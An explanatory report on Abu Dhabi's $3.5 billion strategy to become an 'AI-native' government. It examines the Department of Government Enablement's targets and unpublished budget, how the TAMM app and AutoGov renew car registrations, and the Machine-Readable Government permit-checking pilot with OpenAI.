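# Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion plan for AI-native government services

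## What Abu Dhabi announced and what the $3.5 billion is for

*Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026), published in the business magazine *Fortune* on 14 October 2026, describes a plan by Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government. The emirate is putting 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, into its digital services by 2027. It wants software to take over routine paperwork such as renewing licences, paying bills and booking health appointments. The week before the article appeared, Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at the department in charge, told a conference that a car owner should be able to give consent once and then forget that registrations expire.

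The $3.5 billion is the budget of the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which the emirate announced on 21 January 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025). *Abu Dhabi aims to become world's first fully AI-native government* (Sharma, 2025) covered the launch that day for the Emirati newspaper The National. The money was not new by the time of the *Fortune* report, which came more than halfway through the three-year period.

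### Who is spending the money

The digital strategy belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not to the UAE's federal government. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and government. The federal government has its own ministries and its own budget, which was 71.5 billion dirhams in 2025 according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget 2025*. The UAE also has a country-wide programme to bring AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, using other software) into government work, which The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes. That programme's money and targets are separate from those of Abu Dhabi's strategy.

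Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both President of the UAE and Ruler of Abu Dhabi. He issued the law that created the strategy's lead department in his capacity as Ruler, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Below him, the emirate's Executive Council approves policy, and it approved the digital strategy, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi to invest in $3.54 billion government digital strategy*.

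The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) leads the plan. A September 2023 law, published in full in the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), created DGE by merging four older bodies responsible for government support, human resources, digital affairs and the training of officials. DGE builds and runs the information systems that government entities share, approves electronic connections between them and manages the exchange of their data. It also drafts the emirate's procurement rules, sets the skills that civil servants must have, and runs the single platform through which the public reaches government services.

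DGE can enforce all this. Public bodies and private companies must hand over the documents it needs for its work, and breaking the law or the rules made under it can bring fines of up to 10 million dirhams. DGE may also put an offending entity under financial, administrative and technical supervision. It therefore has legal tools to press for the change it has promised in every government process by 2027. But the Executive Council can exempt any government entity from DGE's rules, and can add to or remove the department's powers.

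### What "AI-native" means

In the official announcement, *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*, the chairman of the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, described an AI-native government as one "seamlessly integrating AI across all government systems". He gives a more useful definition in a Fast Company Middle East interview, *His Excellency Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab on the future of AI*, by contrasting it with "digital-first" government. A digital-first office puts a paper form online but leaves the bureaucracy behind it unchanged. Al Kuttab's example is the driving licence. Instead of digitising the renewal form, DGE asked why people have to keep proving who they are to their own government. If the government already has a record of the driver and the expiry date, most of the form is unnecessary.

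Wesam Lootah, who directs DGE's digital arm, defined AI-native government as "redesigning government around intelligence, anticipation and human outcomes" in Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi’s race to build an AI-native government*. Lootah also spoke of moving away from a government that people have to visit.

A third official, DGE's executive director for cloud operations, went much further. In *A blueprint for the future*, an essay on the website of the technology company Kyndryl, Hamed (2025) imagined sensors feeding live data to specialised AI agents, with policies that "self-adjust to keep pace with change". The essay reads as one official's vision, not as policy. Its general timetable for governments has agents handling routine licensing and benefits within a decade and most routine public services running autonomously only after 2035, so no government would be AI-native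 in that sense in 2027.

The same government could be AI-native under one of these accounts but not another. Al Kuttab's first version could in principle be checked by listing the government's systems and seeing which have AI built in. Lootah's is closer to an aspiration. Lootah also told Fast Company Middle East that meeting the 2027 target does not mean automating everything, and describes the aim for that year as building the foundation for a government that anticipates needs. There is no agreed test and no outside body that awards the title, so Abu Dhabi will be free to declare itself the first AI-native government whenever it chooses. The individual targets are a better basis for holding it accountable.

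### The targets

The first is to move 100% of government operations onto a sovereign cloud, which is rented computing capacity whose data and operation the state intends to keep under its own control. In March 2025, DGE signed a multi-year agreement for the work with Microsoft and Core42, a company in the Abu Dhabi AI group G42.

The plan also promises "digitising and automating 100% of processes". An office that receives an application as a web form and has a clerk approve it on a screen has digitised the process, but the process is automated only when software carries out the steps. A year later, the Department of Government Enablement (2026), in its review of 2025, restated the target as 100% "end-to-end digitisation of government processes", without the word "automating". This may be loose drafting, but digitisation alone is a much easier target, and it is more consistent with Lootah's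 remark that not everything will be automated. Anyone checking the result at the end of 2027 will need to know whether DGE is claiming digitisation alone or automation as well.

The strategy also includes a shared enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which gives the whole government one set of software for accounts, staff records and purchasing instead of a separate set for each department. This may be one of the more consequential items in the plan, because an AI system meant to work across forty-odd entities needs them to record things in the same way. Al Kuttab told Fast Company Middle East that the integration had cut operating costs "by up to 40 percent". That figure is the best case, and the interview doesn't include a starting cost or specify a department. In February 2026 DGE announced a partnership with Inception, another G42 company, to put AI into procurement and staff management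 (Department of Government Enablement, 2026).

The plan also includes over 200 "AI solutions" across government services. DGE also calls these use cases, meaning one application of AI to one government task, and measures its progress by counting them. Use cases vary widely in size. In an interview with Yovchev (2026), *TAMM & AI in Government*, Lootah describes one system that monitors more than 625 road cameras for hazards and another that gives over 10,000 physicians a patient's information during a consultation. Each could count as one use case, as could a small back-office tool.

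Progress toward the target also depends on when a use case starts to count. Abu Dhabi promised that the 200 would be "implemented", but a Department of Government Enablement (DGE) page for innovators advertises over 200 use cases "launched or in development". In December 2026, a DGE official quoted by Pereira (2026) in *AI-native state* said that more than 100 were running live, with about 200 more in the pipeline. Abu Dhabi has therefore met the target if use cases in development count, but if only live systems count, it has passed 100 and may still be well short of 200.

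The announcement set no numerical target for training under its AI for All programme. Government staff were trained first. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported in September 2025 that over 95% of its 30,000-plus government employees had completed AI training, which would mean at least 28,500 people. Training the wider public is a later and larger task. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026) covers AiNative, an October 2026 initiative for citizens, residents and government employees.

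The last two targets are economic. DGE expects the strategy to add over 24 billion dirhams to Abu Dhabi's gross domestic product (GDP) by 2027 and to create more than 5,000 jobs "supporting Emiratisation efforts". Emiratisation is the policy of bringing more UAE citizens into the workforce. The announcement does not specify whether the jobs will be in government or at its suppliers, or whether the figure is net of jobs lost to automation. Dividing the whole budget by 5,000 gives 2.6 million dirhams (around $700,000) per job, so it is fairer to treat the jobs as a by-product of the strategy than as its main purpose.

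### From online forms to TAMM 4.0

Much of this continues work that began years before the strategy. In February 2018 Abu Dhabi launched a unified platform then spelled "Tam", with a prototype the public could try in a shopping mall (TahawulTech, 2018). The platform is now TAMM, Arabic for "consider it done". Yovchev traces its origin to Ghadan 21, the emirate's programme to speed up development, and an official quoted by the Abu Dhabi Media Office called the TAMM app "a product of Ghadan 21". An October 2018 press release carried by Zawya (2018) set out a plan to arrange more than 1,600 government services into 80 "journeys", each covering everything a person needs for one purpose. Before that, Lootah told Yovchev, people had to navigate 80 different websites and apps. TAMM 3.0 followed in 2024 with over 800 services, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2024), and put an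 AI assistant at the centre. In TAMM 4.0, released in October 2025, the assistant began completing many services for people instead of guiding them to a form, according to the public-service network Apolitical. That release also introduced AutoGov, which handles recurring tasks for users who switch it on.

The Abu Dhabi government had been building a common platform since 2018, so it would have spent something on computers, software and staff training in 2025–2027 under any strategy. It is unclear from the announcement how much of the 13 billion dirhams goes beyond that.

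### How large the sum is

DGE put the emirate's population at more than 4.1 million in January 2026. The plan's 13 billion dirhams therefore works out to about 3,170 dirhams (roughly $860) per person over three years, or a little under $290 a year. The credit-rating agency S&P uses a lower population figure, 3.8 million, which would raise the three-year amount to about $930.

The strategy is expensive for a software project but a small share of Abu Dhabi's government spending. Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s non-oil sector activity to drive 2.5 percent GDP growth* quotes an S&P assumption that the emirate will hold its spending at around 300 billion dirhams, evidently a yearly figure. If DGE spends its 13 billion dirhams evenly over three years, that is 4.3 billion a year, or about 1.4% of the total.

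Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $3.5 billion. The January 2025 announcement gives only the total, without splitting it by year, target or department, and DGE's September 2025 update and January 2026 review repeat that total. Searches found no breakdown elsewhere and no prices for the main contracts. DGE's founding law requires the department to send periodic reports to the Abu Dhabi Executive Office but does not require it to publish them. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the budget goes to cloud contracts and how much to training, or whether the figure includes the salaries of existing government employees. The $3.5 billion is planned spending, and it is unclear how much of it DGE has spent so far.

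### The 24 billion dirhams

The GDP projection is the nearest thing in the announcement to a claim that the strategy will pay for itself. DGE expects 24 billion dirhams of additional output against 13 billion dirhams of spending, or about 1.85 dirhams for each dirham spent. GDP measures what everyone in the emirate produces, not what the treasury gets back, so this ratio doesn't mean the government will make an 85% profit.

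Part of the gain also comes directly from the spending, because GDP includes what a government spends on goods and services produced at home. If DGE pays a local programmer one dirham, GDP rises by one dirham whether or not the program works. If it buys a server from abroad, the purchase is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so GDP doesn't change. If *m* is the share of the budget spent on imports, the spending alone adds 13 × (1 − *m*) billion dirhams. With no imports, that is 13 of the 24 billion, and better services and knock-on business have to produce the other 11 billion. If half the money goes abroad, the spending adds 6.5 billion, and they have to produce 17.5 billion. Without a breakdown of the budget, nobody outside can tell which case is closer to the truth, and the announcement includes no method for working it out.

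Spending 13 billion dirhams on roads or clinics would also have raised GDP, and DGE's announcement does not estimate how the digital strategy compares with the next best use of the money. It also does not mention what the new systems will cost to run after 2027. However, GDP also omits some of the strategy's benefits. Residents benefit from spending less time in service centres, but the time saved adds to GDP only if they or the clerks use it for paid work, so the strategy could make life in Abu Dhabi noticeably easier and still miss its GDP figure.

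DGE made the forecast in January 2025 and repeated it in January 2026, but conditions have since changed. The Emirate of Abu Dhabi's *Supplement dated 10 April 2026 to the Offering Circular* (2026), a notice to buyers of its bonds, warned of attacks on the emirate's territory during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, and of damage the government had not finished assessing. The rating agency Fitch Ratings then projected that Abu Dhabi's economy would shrink by 1% in 2026.

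S&P's 2025 figures of $75,400 in output per person and 3.8 million people imply an economy of about 1,050 billion dirhams, so a 1% fall would be about 10.5 billion. The strategy's projected 24 billion comes to 8 billion a year if DGE means a total over three years, which its wording leaves unclear. The swings of an oil economy in wartime would hide an effect of that size, so Abu Dhabi's 2027 GDP will not show whether the projection was right. DGE would have to publish how it calculated the number for anyone to check it.

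## How TAMM and AutoGov complete a service without an application

The easiest way to understand AutoGov is to follow one recurring task through it, such as car registration. Ruba Al Hassan uses this example herself, and public bodies have set out what a renewal requires.

### What a renewal involves without AutoGov

Nobody may drive an unregistered car in the UAE. To register one, the owner has to get it through an inspection, insure it, clear any traffic fines and pay a fee, according to *Registering vehicles* (2026) on the UAE government's website, u.ae. Cars made in the last three years are exempt from the inspection.

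These steps used to be hard to coordinate. Welsch interviewed Hammad Hanif Pasha, an IT consultant who has lived in Abu Dhabi since 2010, for *Consider it done*, a feature on Microsoft's news site. Pasha recalled that the steps took him three or four days. The registration had to go through on the day the new insurance began, or the driver had to buy an extra one-day policy to make the dates match. With TAMM 3.0, the version before AutoGov, Pasha could do everything in the app except the inspection. The chatbot recommended a type of policy and synchronised it with the registration.

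Renewing a car registration in the TAMM app is now quick. According to the *Guide on Car Registration and Renewal in Abu Dhabi*, published by the classifieds site dubizzle, the owner picks the car, the software checks the fines, insurance and inspection, and the owner pays and chooses how to receive the new card. A digital service might take two minutes, according to Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), which summarises an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar. AutoGov is intended to save people even that time.

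Most of the time saved since Pasha's three or four days therefore came from combining the services in one app, before AutoGov existed. AutoGov mainly saves owners from having to remember. This is still useful, because an owner who forgets ends up with a car that nobody may drive.

### One registration, from consent to confirmation

Al Hassan told Rashid that AutoGov is optional, so the owner first has to switch it on, enter preferences and consent to the app acting for them. Users can also set "automation levels" for different services, according to *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* (Lacsina, 2025) in Gulf News. These might determine, for example, whether the app asks before each payment. DGE does not appear to have published the levels or AutoGov's terms of use, so it is unclear how finely an owner can adjust the automation. To renew a car's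 registration, the app would need to know at least which vehicle it is for, how to pay and where to send the new card.

After that, the owner waits. Lootah told Yovchev that AutoGov detects when a licence renewal is approaching, checks eligibility and coordinates across the entities involved. Detection is the easiest of these steps, because the software only has to compare the expiry date in the traffic record with today's date.

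Checking eligibility means going through the conditions for registration, which Abu Dhabi's police were already doing by computer years earlier. In Abu Dhabi Police's *Abu Dhabi Licensing Department E renewal of Vehicle Licenses* (2021), an officer described a website that confirmed the owner's information, then verified the insurance and inspection certificates and the payment of fines. AutoGov presumably relies on similar checks, but nobody has to open a website to start them.

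Someone has to take an older car to a testing centre for inspection, so Al Hassan's statement that "I don't ever have to think about my car registration ever again" can be literally true only for newer cars, unless somebody comes to collect the vehicle. AutoGov could send a reminder or book a slot, but it is unclear whether it does either. Insurance is also awkward to automate, because owners may want to compare prices or change their cover. Officials do not appear to have explained whether AutoGov buys a policy, extends the old one or waits for the owner to get one.

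If every check succeeds, the software moves on to payment. According to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026), AutoGov handles the paperwork and pays whatever the user owes without a prompt. In Entrepreneur Middle East's *H.E. Ruba Al Hassan On Abu Dhabi's AI-Ready Vision*, Al Hassan said that AutoGov renews trade licences, the permits that businesses need to operate, and notifies the owner when it has finished. The owner of a car probably gets a similar message after a renewal.

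### When a step fails

The officials' accounts follow a renewal in which everything works. What happens when something doesn't work is largely undocumented.

UAE rules let owners pay fines together with the registration fee, so AutoGov may include any unpaid fines in its payment. But an owner who thinks a fine is mistaken may want to contest it first, and few people would want a large fine paid from their account without notice. An owner whose car fails inspection needs to hear early enough to repair it and have it tested again before the old registration runs out. If the bank declines the card, the software could try again, ask for another card or let the registration lapse. An owner who has stopped thinking about the renewal is unlikely to notice a lapse.

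Dubai had addressed some of these problems by 2018. The Roads and Transport Authority's *Auto Renewal Subscription* (2018), a user manual for automatic car registration, describes how owners set the most they are willing to pay in fines and how many days before expiry the renewal should start, up to 90. They also enter an email address for notifications and connect an electronic wallet. The service rejects cars without insurance or an inspection, cars whose registration has already expired, and owners without a wallet. AutoGov may well have similar settings, but DGE does not seem to have described any.

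When the software fails, users can turn to a person for help. Welsch also interviewed Chloe Wilson, a resident who was on her way to Britain when an immigration agent told her that her visa paperwork was incomplete and she couldn't leave. She didn't find an answer in the TAMM app right away, so she called the helpline. An agent there told her the update was under way, and she was able to travel. Microsoft supplies technology to TAMM, so it had a reason to choose a story that ends well. Even so, automatic renewals are likely to run into this kind of fault, in which one office has approved something but another office's screen doesn't show it yet.

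It is also unclear how many services AutoGov covers. The Department of Government Enablement's launch statement (2025) named licence renewals, utility payments and routine healthcare appointments, out of more than 1,100 services on TAMM. Counterpoint Research lists car registration and the national identity card among the documents AutoGov renews. The identity card is harder to renew without an application than car registration, because the person may have to provide a new photo. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2024) announced that TAMM would check in real time whether the photo for a new card meets the rules, in partnership with the federal identity authority.

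All of this evidence comes from officials describing their own product. Pasha's renewal went through the chatbot, not AutoGov, and Rashid presents car registration that owners can forget about as something Al Hassan wants. There appears to be no public case of AutoGov completing the whole process for one resident's car, from consent to a new registration.

### What has to exist first

An app must identify a car's owner before it can renew the car's registration for them, because a wrong match could lead it to renew a stranger's car and bill the user. The Abu Dhabi Police website required people to register with their Emirates ID, the national identity card, and matched it against their traffic profile, the record that ties a person to their vehicles and fines. TAMM extends the same principle to the whole government. ADIO, the emirate's investment office, advertises this as "One account, one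 identity, one inbox."

As with the shared ERP system, the offices involved have to record things the same way. Suppose the police file a car under its plate number and an insurer files it under its chassis number. Software that searches the insurer's records for the plate will find nothing and may treat the car as uninsured. Shared data standards prevent this by specifying which identifiers and formats everyone uses. Lootah told Yovchev that each of the 40-plus government entities has its own data, processes and "institutional logic", and that getting them to work as one was an organisational problem before it was a technical one. DGE responded by building common standards and infrastructure for the entities to connect to, so that each would no longer maintain its own.

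A car registration needs only a few of those entities, but it also needs private companies, since an insurer holds the policy and a bank holds the money. TAMM had over 90 public and private partners when AutoGov launched, according to the Department of Government Enablement. TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi announces TAMM Marketplace* (2026) describes a new feature in the app that combines the government's vehicle data with the whole process of buying and selling a used car. AutoGov would benefit from a connection to this feature, because automatic renewals need to stop when an owner sells a car.

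Finally, the app has to take a payment while the owner is doing something else. TAMM has a payment feature called Abu Dhabi Pay. DGE worked with First Abu Dhabi Bank to add AI tools for managing bills to the feature in 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. It is unclear whether AutoGov takes payments through Abu Dhabi Pay or from a card the user stores separately.

Some of this groundwork is older than TAMM. Fast Company Middle East traces the gradual integration of services back 20 years, to the opening of the first government customer service centre. By 2022, when it presented a combined set of services for drivers, the Department of Government Enablement (2022) already described 100% of government services as available digitally. This meant that people could apply online for more than 700 services, not that the services were automated. AutoGov seems to be a fairly small addition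 to this older system, at least for renewals.

### Three kinds of automation

Al Askar told Ghaith (2025), a reporter for the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, that TAMM's services are "predictive, personalised and proactive at every step". Official statements often don't distinguish between these words, which cover fixed rules, language models and predictions. Only some of TAMM's tasks need AI, and the three techniques fail in different ways.

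A fixed rule triggered by a date is enough for the basic car renewal. The rule is to renew the registration if it expires within *n* days, the insurance is valid, the car has passed its inspection or is exempt, the fines are below the owner's limit and the payment goes through. If any condition fails, the rule is to contact the owner. Programmers could have written this decades ago. Dubai's 2018 manual does not mention AI, and the Australian state of New South Wales has automatic registration renewal for pensioners, according to the NSW Government's *Registration concessions and automatic renewal for pensioners*. Paying a monthly utility bill is no harder, and direct debits already do it. A rule gives the same answer every time it gets the same data, so when it fails, the usual cause is a wrong record or a situation its programmers didn't think of.

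AI would be more useful when a fixed rule can't complete the renewal. Lootah describes AutoGov as "agentic", meaning it works as an AI agent. If a car's insurance had lapsed, an agent could collect quotes, ask the owner to choose one, buy the policy and resume the renewal. This would improve on Dubai's older service, which rejects such cars. It is unclear whether AutoGov can do this, but DGE could settle the question by publishing how AutoGov handles a few ordinary failures.

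Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to read and write it, are useful for handling requests that people type or say in their own words. Someone might write "my licence is about to run out" and mean a driving licence, a trade licence or the registration of a car. No list of rules covers every possible phrasing, but a language model can usually work out the meaning or ask. It can also misunderstand the request or give a wrong answer confidently.

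A prediction estimates something that is not yet in any record. The expiry date of a car's registration is already in the police database, so nobody has to predict it. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) blurred this distinction in a strategy update describing AI that "monitors citizen and resident life events to predictively trigger relevant services". If the life event is a birth that the parents have just registered, a rule can trigger the service because the birth is already on record.

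Abu Dhabi's health system has a clearer example of prediction. Rashid describes AI that highlights a patient's risk of conditions such as diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, which a doctor can review before deciding on treatment. A risk score can be wrong about a particular person even when the data are correct and the software works as intended. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% chance of developing diabetes, about 80 won't develop it. Offering all 100 a check-up may still be sensible because an unnecessary check-up does little harm, but refusing someone a permit based on a score like that would be much harder to justify.

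AutoGov could use either a rule or a prediction to book health appointments. A rule can book the same check-up every year, but choosing who needs an extra test takes a prediction. DGE's launch statement mentions only "routine healthcare appointments", which sounds more like a rule.

### The AI Assistant and document scanning

The TAMM AI Assistant is the part of the app that most clearly depends on a language model. DGE introduced it in October 2024 at GITEX, an annual technology fair in Dubai. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, one of its first services was vehicle licence renewal, which users could complete entirely in conversation, including choosing insurance. The assistant takes spoken requests in Arabic and English and tailors what it offers to a person's past behaviour. Apolitical reports that it can understand and reply in more than 90 languages.

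According to Welsch, TAMM 3.0 ran on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and on Compass 2.0, a G42 platform that gives access to many AI models. Those models included Jais, which specialises in Arabic, and OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so DGE may well have replaced it.

DGE does not appear to have published a detailed design for the assistant, but in systems of this type the language model usually identifies the service the person wants, fills in the details the government already has and asks for the rest. It then sends a structured request to the ordinary software for that service, which applies the rules and can reject the request. If TAMM works this way, the model can't register an uninsured car by misreading a sentence, because a different program checks the insurance. It could still start the wrong service or recommend a poor insurance policy. According to the Department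 of Government Enablement (2025), the assistant resolves most requests while human agents concentrate on complex queries.

TAMM 4.0 added a document scanner called AI Vision and a feature called Smart Guide, which takes users through complicated procedures with spoken and visual prompts. Scanners like this recognise the text in a photograph of a document and copy it into the right boxes. DGE promises "error-free submissions". This is more believable if it means catching a blurred date or a missing page before the user submits, since a promise that the scanner never misreads anything would be too strong.

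Scanning is most useful for papers from outside the government's records, such as a foreign marriage certificate. It should rarely be necessary for a car registration. If an owner has to photograph an inspection certificate for the app, the link to the testing centre probably isn't working.

DGE prepared another version of TAMM for GITEX in December 2026. It includes an AI-powered system called GovIQ, according to Aletihad's *إطلاق النسخة الأحدث من منصة «تم» المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* (Rasheed, 2026) describes a forthcoming digital contact centre in TAMM. People will explain what they need in their own words, in Arabic or English, and the service will direct them to the right government entity. This is a good use for a language model, since people often don't know which office is responsible for their problem.

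### Reporting a broken streetlight

TAMM also lets residents report faults in the street by photographing them. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) presented "Take a Photo & Report" as new in October 2025, although Welsch had described a similar feature in TAMM 3.0, where the assistant helped the resident fill in the report and then sent updates on the repair. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example of a broken streetlight. The resident photographs it, and the app sends the report to the right department, which cannot close the request until the resident confirms that the light works.

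AI is useful here because it can tell a streetlight from a traffic signal in a photograph, which a fixed rule cannot do, though a menu of common faults would get the report to the same department with a few more taps. The confirmation may be more valuable, and it needs no AI. Without it, a department under pressure to show quick results might mark a job as done before anyone has fixed the light.

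The rule depends on residents replying, but some will forget, and others will have been visitors who have since gone home. It is unclear whether TAMM closes a request after a few weeks without a reply. If it does, a department could still skip a repair and wait for the request to close. If it doesn't, the list of open requests will fill up with finished repairs. Residents also can't judge every repair equally well. A badly filled pothole, for example, may look fine until the next heavy rain.

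AutoGov, as Al Hassan describes it, asks for the resident's agreement at the beginning and sends a notice at the end. A car owner who wanted more control could have the app ask again just before it pays, which would add one tap a year. The automation levels that Lacsina reported may already allow this.

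## How government rules are written so that AI can check permits

Registering a car depends on a few conditions that can be checked in government databases. Other permits depend on pages of regulations, which an official has to compare with the applicant's documents. On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi launched Machine-Readable Government, a project with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, to have AI do a first round of this comparison. According to a report from the state news agency WAM, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), the project puts "a defined set" of policies and regulations into a form that AI can use to help officials with routine checks.

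The partnership began early in 2026, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). By the November launch, a first pilot was already in production at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA), where it checks food imports. "In production" normally means that software handles real cases, not just tests. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DGE leads the project and that the pilot uses OpenAI's models, running in data centres inside the UAE.

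### One shipment of coffee

Pereira reports that Saud Al Dhawyani, a DGE official, used imported coffee beans as an example when explaining the pilot to a GITEX audience in December 2026. Al Dhawyani did not go through the individual rules, so the clauses and figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a company wants to import ten tonnes of roasted coffee. Long before it applies, officials and engineers have chosen the relevant regulations and split them into separate conditions. One sentence might require a health certificate issued no more than 60 days before the goods arrive. The structured version specifies the type of document, the two dates to compare, the maximum gap between them and the clause number. The clause number must be kept with the condition from the start so that the software can later show which clause a finding came from.

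When the application arrives, the software extracts the relevant details from the documents and compares them with the conditions.

| Invented clause | Condition | What the application contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | The importer holds a valid food trading licence | A licence that runs until next March | Meets the rule |
| 7.2 | The health certificate is no more than 60 days old on arrival | A certificate 71 days old | Breaks the rule |
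| 9.3 | The beans contain at most 5 micrograms per kilogram of ochratoxin A, a toxin from mould | A laboratory result of 3.1 | Meets the rule |
| 12.1 | The packaging gives "reasonable protection" against damp | Jute sacks with a plastic lining | Needs an official's judgement |

An official then opens the application and sees the problem with clause 7.2. The finding links to the clause, so the official can read the original wording, check the date on the certificate, and either ask for a new certificate or refuse the shipment. In the government's account, a person makes this final decision, although a busy official may not check every finding carefully.

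The software can check only what is in the documents. It can compare a laboratory result with a limit, but it can't verify that the laboratory tested these beans rather than a cleaner batch, so ADAFSA will still need inspectors to open some of the sacks.

DGE plans to use the method well beyond food. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) lists construction permits, business and freelance licensing, staff rules, procurement and data access, and reports that the system will connect to TAMM. The article also mentions use cases "active across 40 government entities". Al Dhawyani gives a similar figure for all of the government's AI use cases, so this probably doesn't mean that 40 entities have machine-readable rules. The only pilot that CairoScene and Gulf News name is for food imports.

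The framework is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This stated limit seems to cover freelance licences, which determine whether somebody may legally work for themselves. AI could still check these applications if the limit excludes only autonomous decisions, so that AI may check any application as long as an official signs the decision. But the limit would then add little to the general promise that officials decide.

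### Rules as code

Programmers have been translating law into software for decades. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues rewrote a large part of a British statute as rules that a computer could apply. One provision makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or has settled there. As a logical rule, it looks roughly like this:

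*x* is a citizen **if** *x* was born in the UK **and** *y* is a parent of *x* **and** (*y* was a citizen **or** *y* was settled in the UK) when *x* was born.

The program works backwards to determine whether a particular child is a citizen. It looks for a rule that concludes someone is a citizen, identifies the facts the rule needs and prompts the user for any that are missing. It can then list the rules it used to reach the answer, which serves much the same purpose as linking a finding to a clause.

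The term "rules as code" came later and refers to something more ambitious. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, describes governments publishing an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the ordinary text. Ideally, lawyers, policy staff and programmers write the two versions together. If a programmer asks whether "60 days" includes the day of issue, the drafters can then still clarify the rule.

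Abu Dhabi's project, as Gulf News describes it, translates existing policies and regulations. That is quicker, but every gap in the originals carries over into the translation. The translators also need a procedure for updates. If ADAFSA bans beans from a region on Monday and the structured version doesn't change until Thursday, the software will approve three days of shipments it should have stopped.

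CairoScene reports that once several departments' rules are in one format, officials can also search them for overlaps and conflicts, and test a change before making it. These uses may matter more than faster permits. To test a 45-day limit on certificates, for example, ADAFSA could run last year's applications through the new rule and count how many would fail.

Anticipatory services also require machine-readable rules. Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, argues that British public services should make people offers instead of waiting for claims, and that a proactive system "needs rules a machine can apply". AutoGov can renew a trade licence without an application only if software can work out whether the business still qualifies.

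### What survives the translation

Rules based on thresholds, lists and deadlines are the easiest to turn into code. A computer can easily check whether 3.1 is less than 5, whether a country is on a list or whether a date has passed.

Even numerical rules leave room for choice. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the same recorded speeds from one car's hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, and whether to forgive a driver who was barely over the limit.

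The coffee rules would raise similar questions. If the laboratory reports 5.2 micrograms with a margin of error of 0.4, the true figure may be under the limit of 5, and somebody has to decide whether the shipment passes. When officials decide case by case, importers may get different answers. Code would apply the same answer to every importer, but an engineer would have chosen it, and few importers would know about that choice unless ADAFSA published the structured rules.

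Words such as "reasonable" are harder for a program to check. Drafters often use them on purpose, because nobody can list every acceptable way to pack coffee. The British Nationality Act also has phrases like this, such as "good character", and a logic program can do little with them except refer them to a person. ADAFSA could replace "reasonable protection" with a minimum thickness of plastic. A computer could check that, but the rule would then exclude a better material that nobody had thought of. Loosemore warns governments to be clear-eyed about what they will lose, then immediately brings up policy grey areas.

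In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, introduced a bill that would generally prevent federal agencies from automating discretionary decisions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

Exceptions cause a different problem, because they often depend on facts missing from the application. For example, samples for a trade fair might not need a health certificate. If an importer sends five kilograms without stating why, the software could treat the shipment as an ordinary import and reject it, assume that it is a sample, or ask the importer. Each option is easy to program, but the regulation may not specify which is right. The exception may also be in a separate circular that nobody included in the defined set, in which case the software will consistently apply the main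 rule to shipments that are exempt.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the food authority requires Arabic labels on the bags before they enter the country, while customs lets importers add labels afterwards in a warehouse. Lawyers usually apply a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. If the later rule is also the more general, these two principles conflict. Software can flag the contradiction, but people with authority over both departments have to settle it.

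### Fixed code or a language model

A machine-readable rule can be fixed code, like the check on a car's expiry date, or tidy text that a language model reads alongside the application. CairoScene's phrase "automated compliance checks" could describe either. OpenAI's involvement doesn't show which is meant, since a language model could also write the code or only extract figures from certificates.

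Fixed code, as used for car renewals, gives more repeatable results than a language model, which can give different answers on different runs, mostly in borderline cases. If a model accepts a certain kind of packaging 80% of the time, and each run is independent, two importers who use that packaging will get different findings about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Engineers can reduce this variation, but a new version of the model may change the answers again.

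A language model can handle far more of the rules' text than fixed code can. It can assess from a description of the sacks whether they offer "reasonable protection" and give reasons, while fixed code can only pass the question to an official. It can also read certificates from dozens of countries in different layouts and languages. However, it may produce a confident finding when the rule doesn't settle the case.

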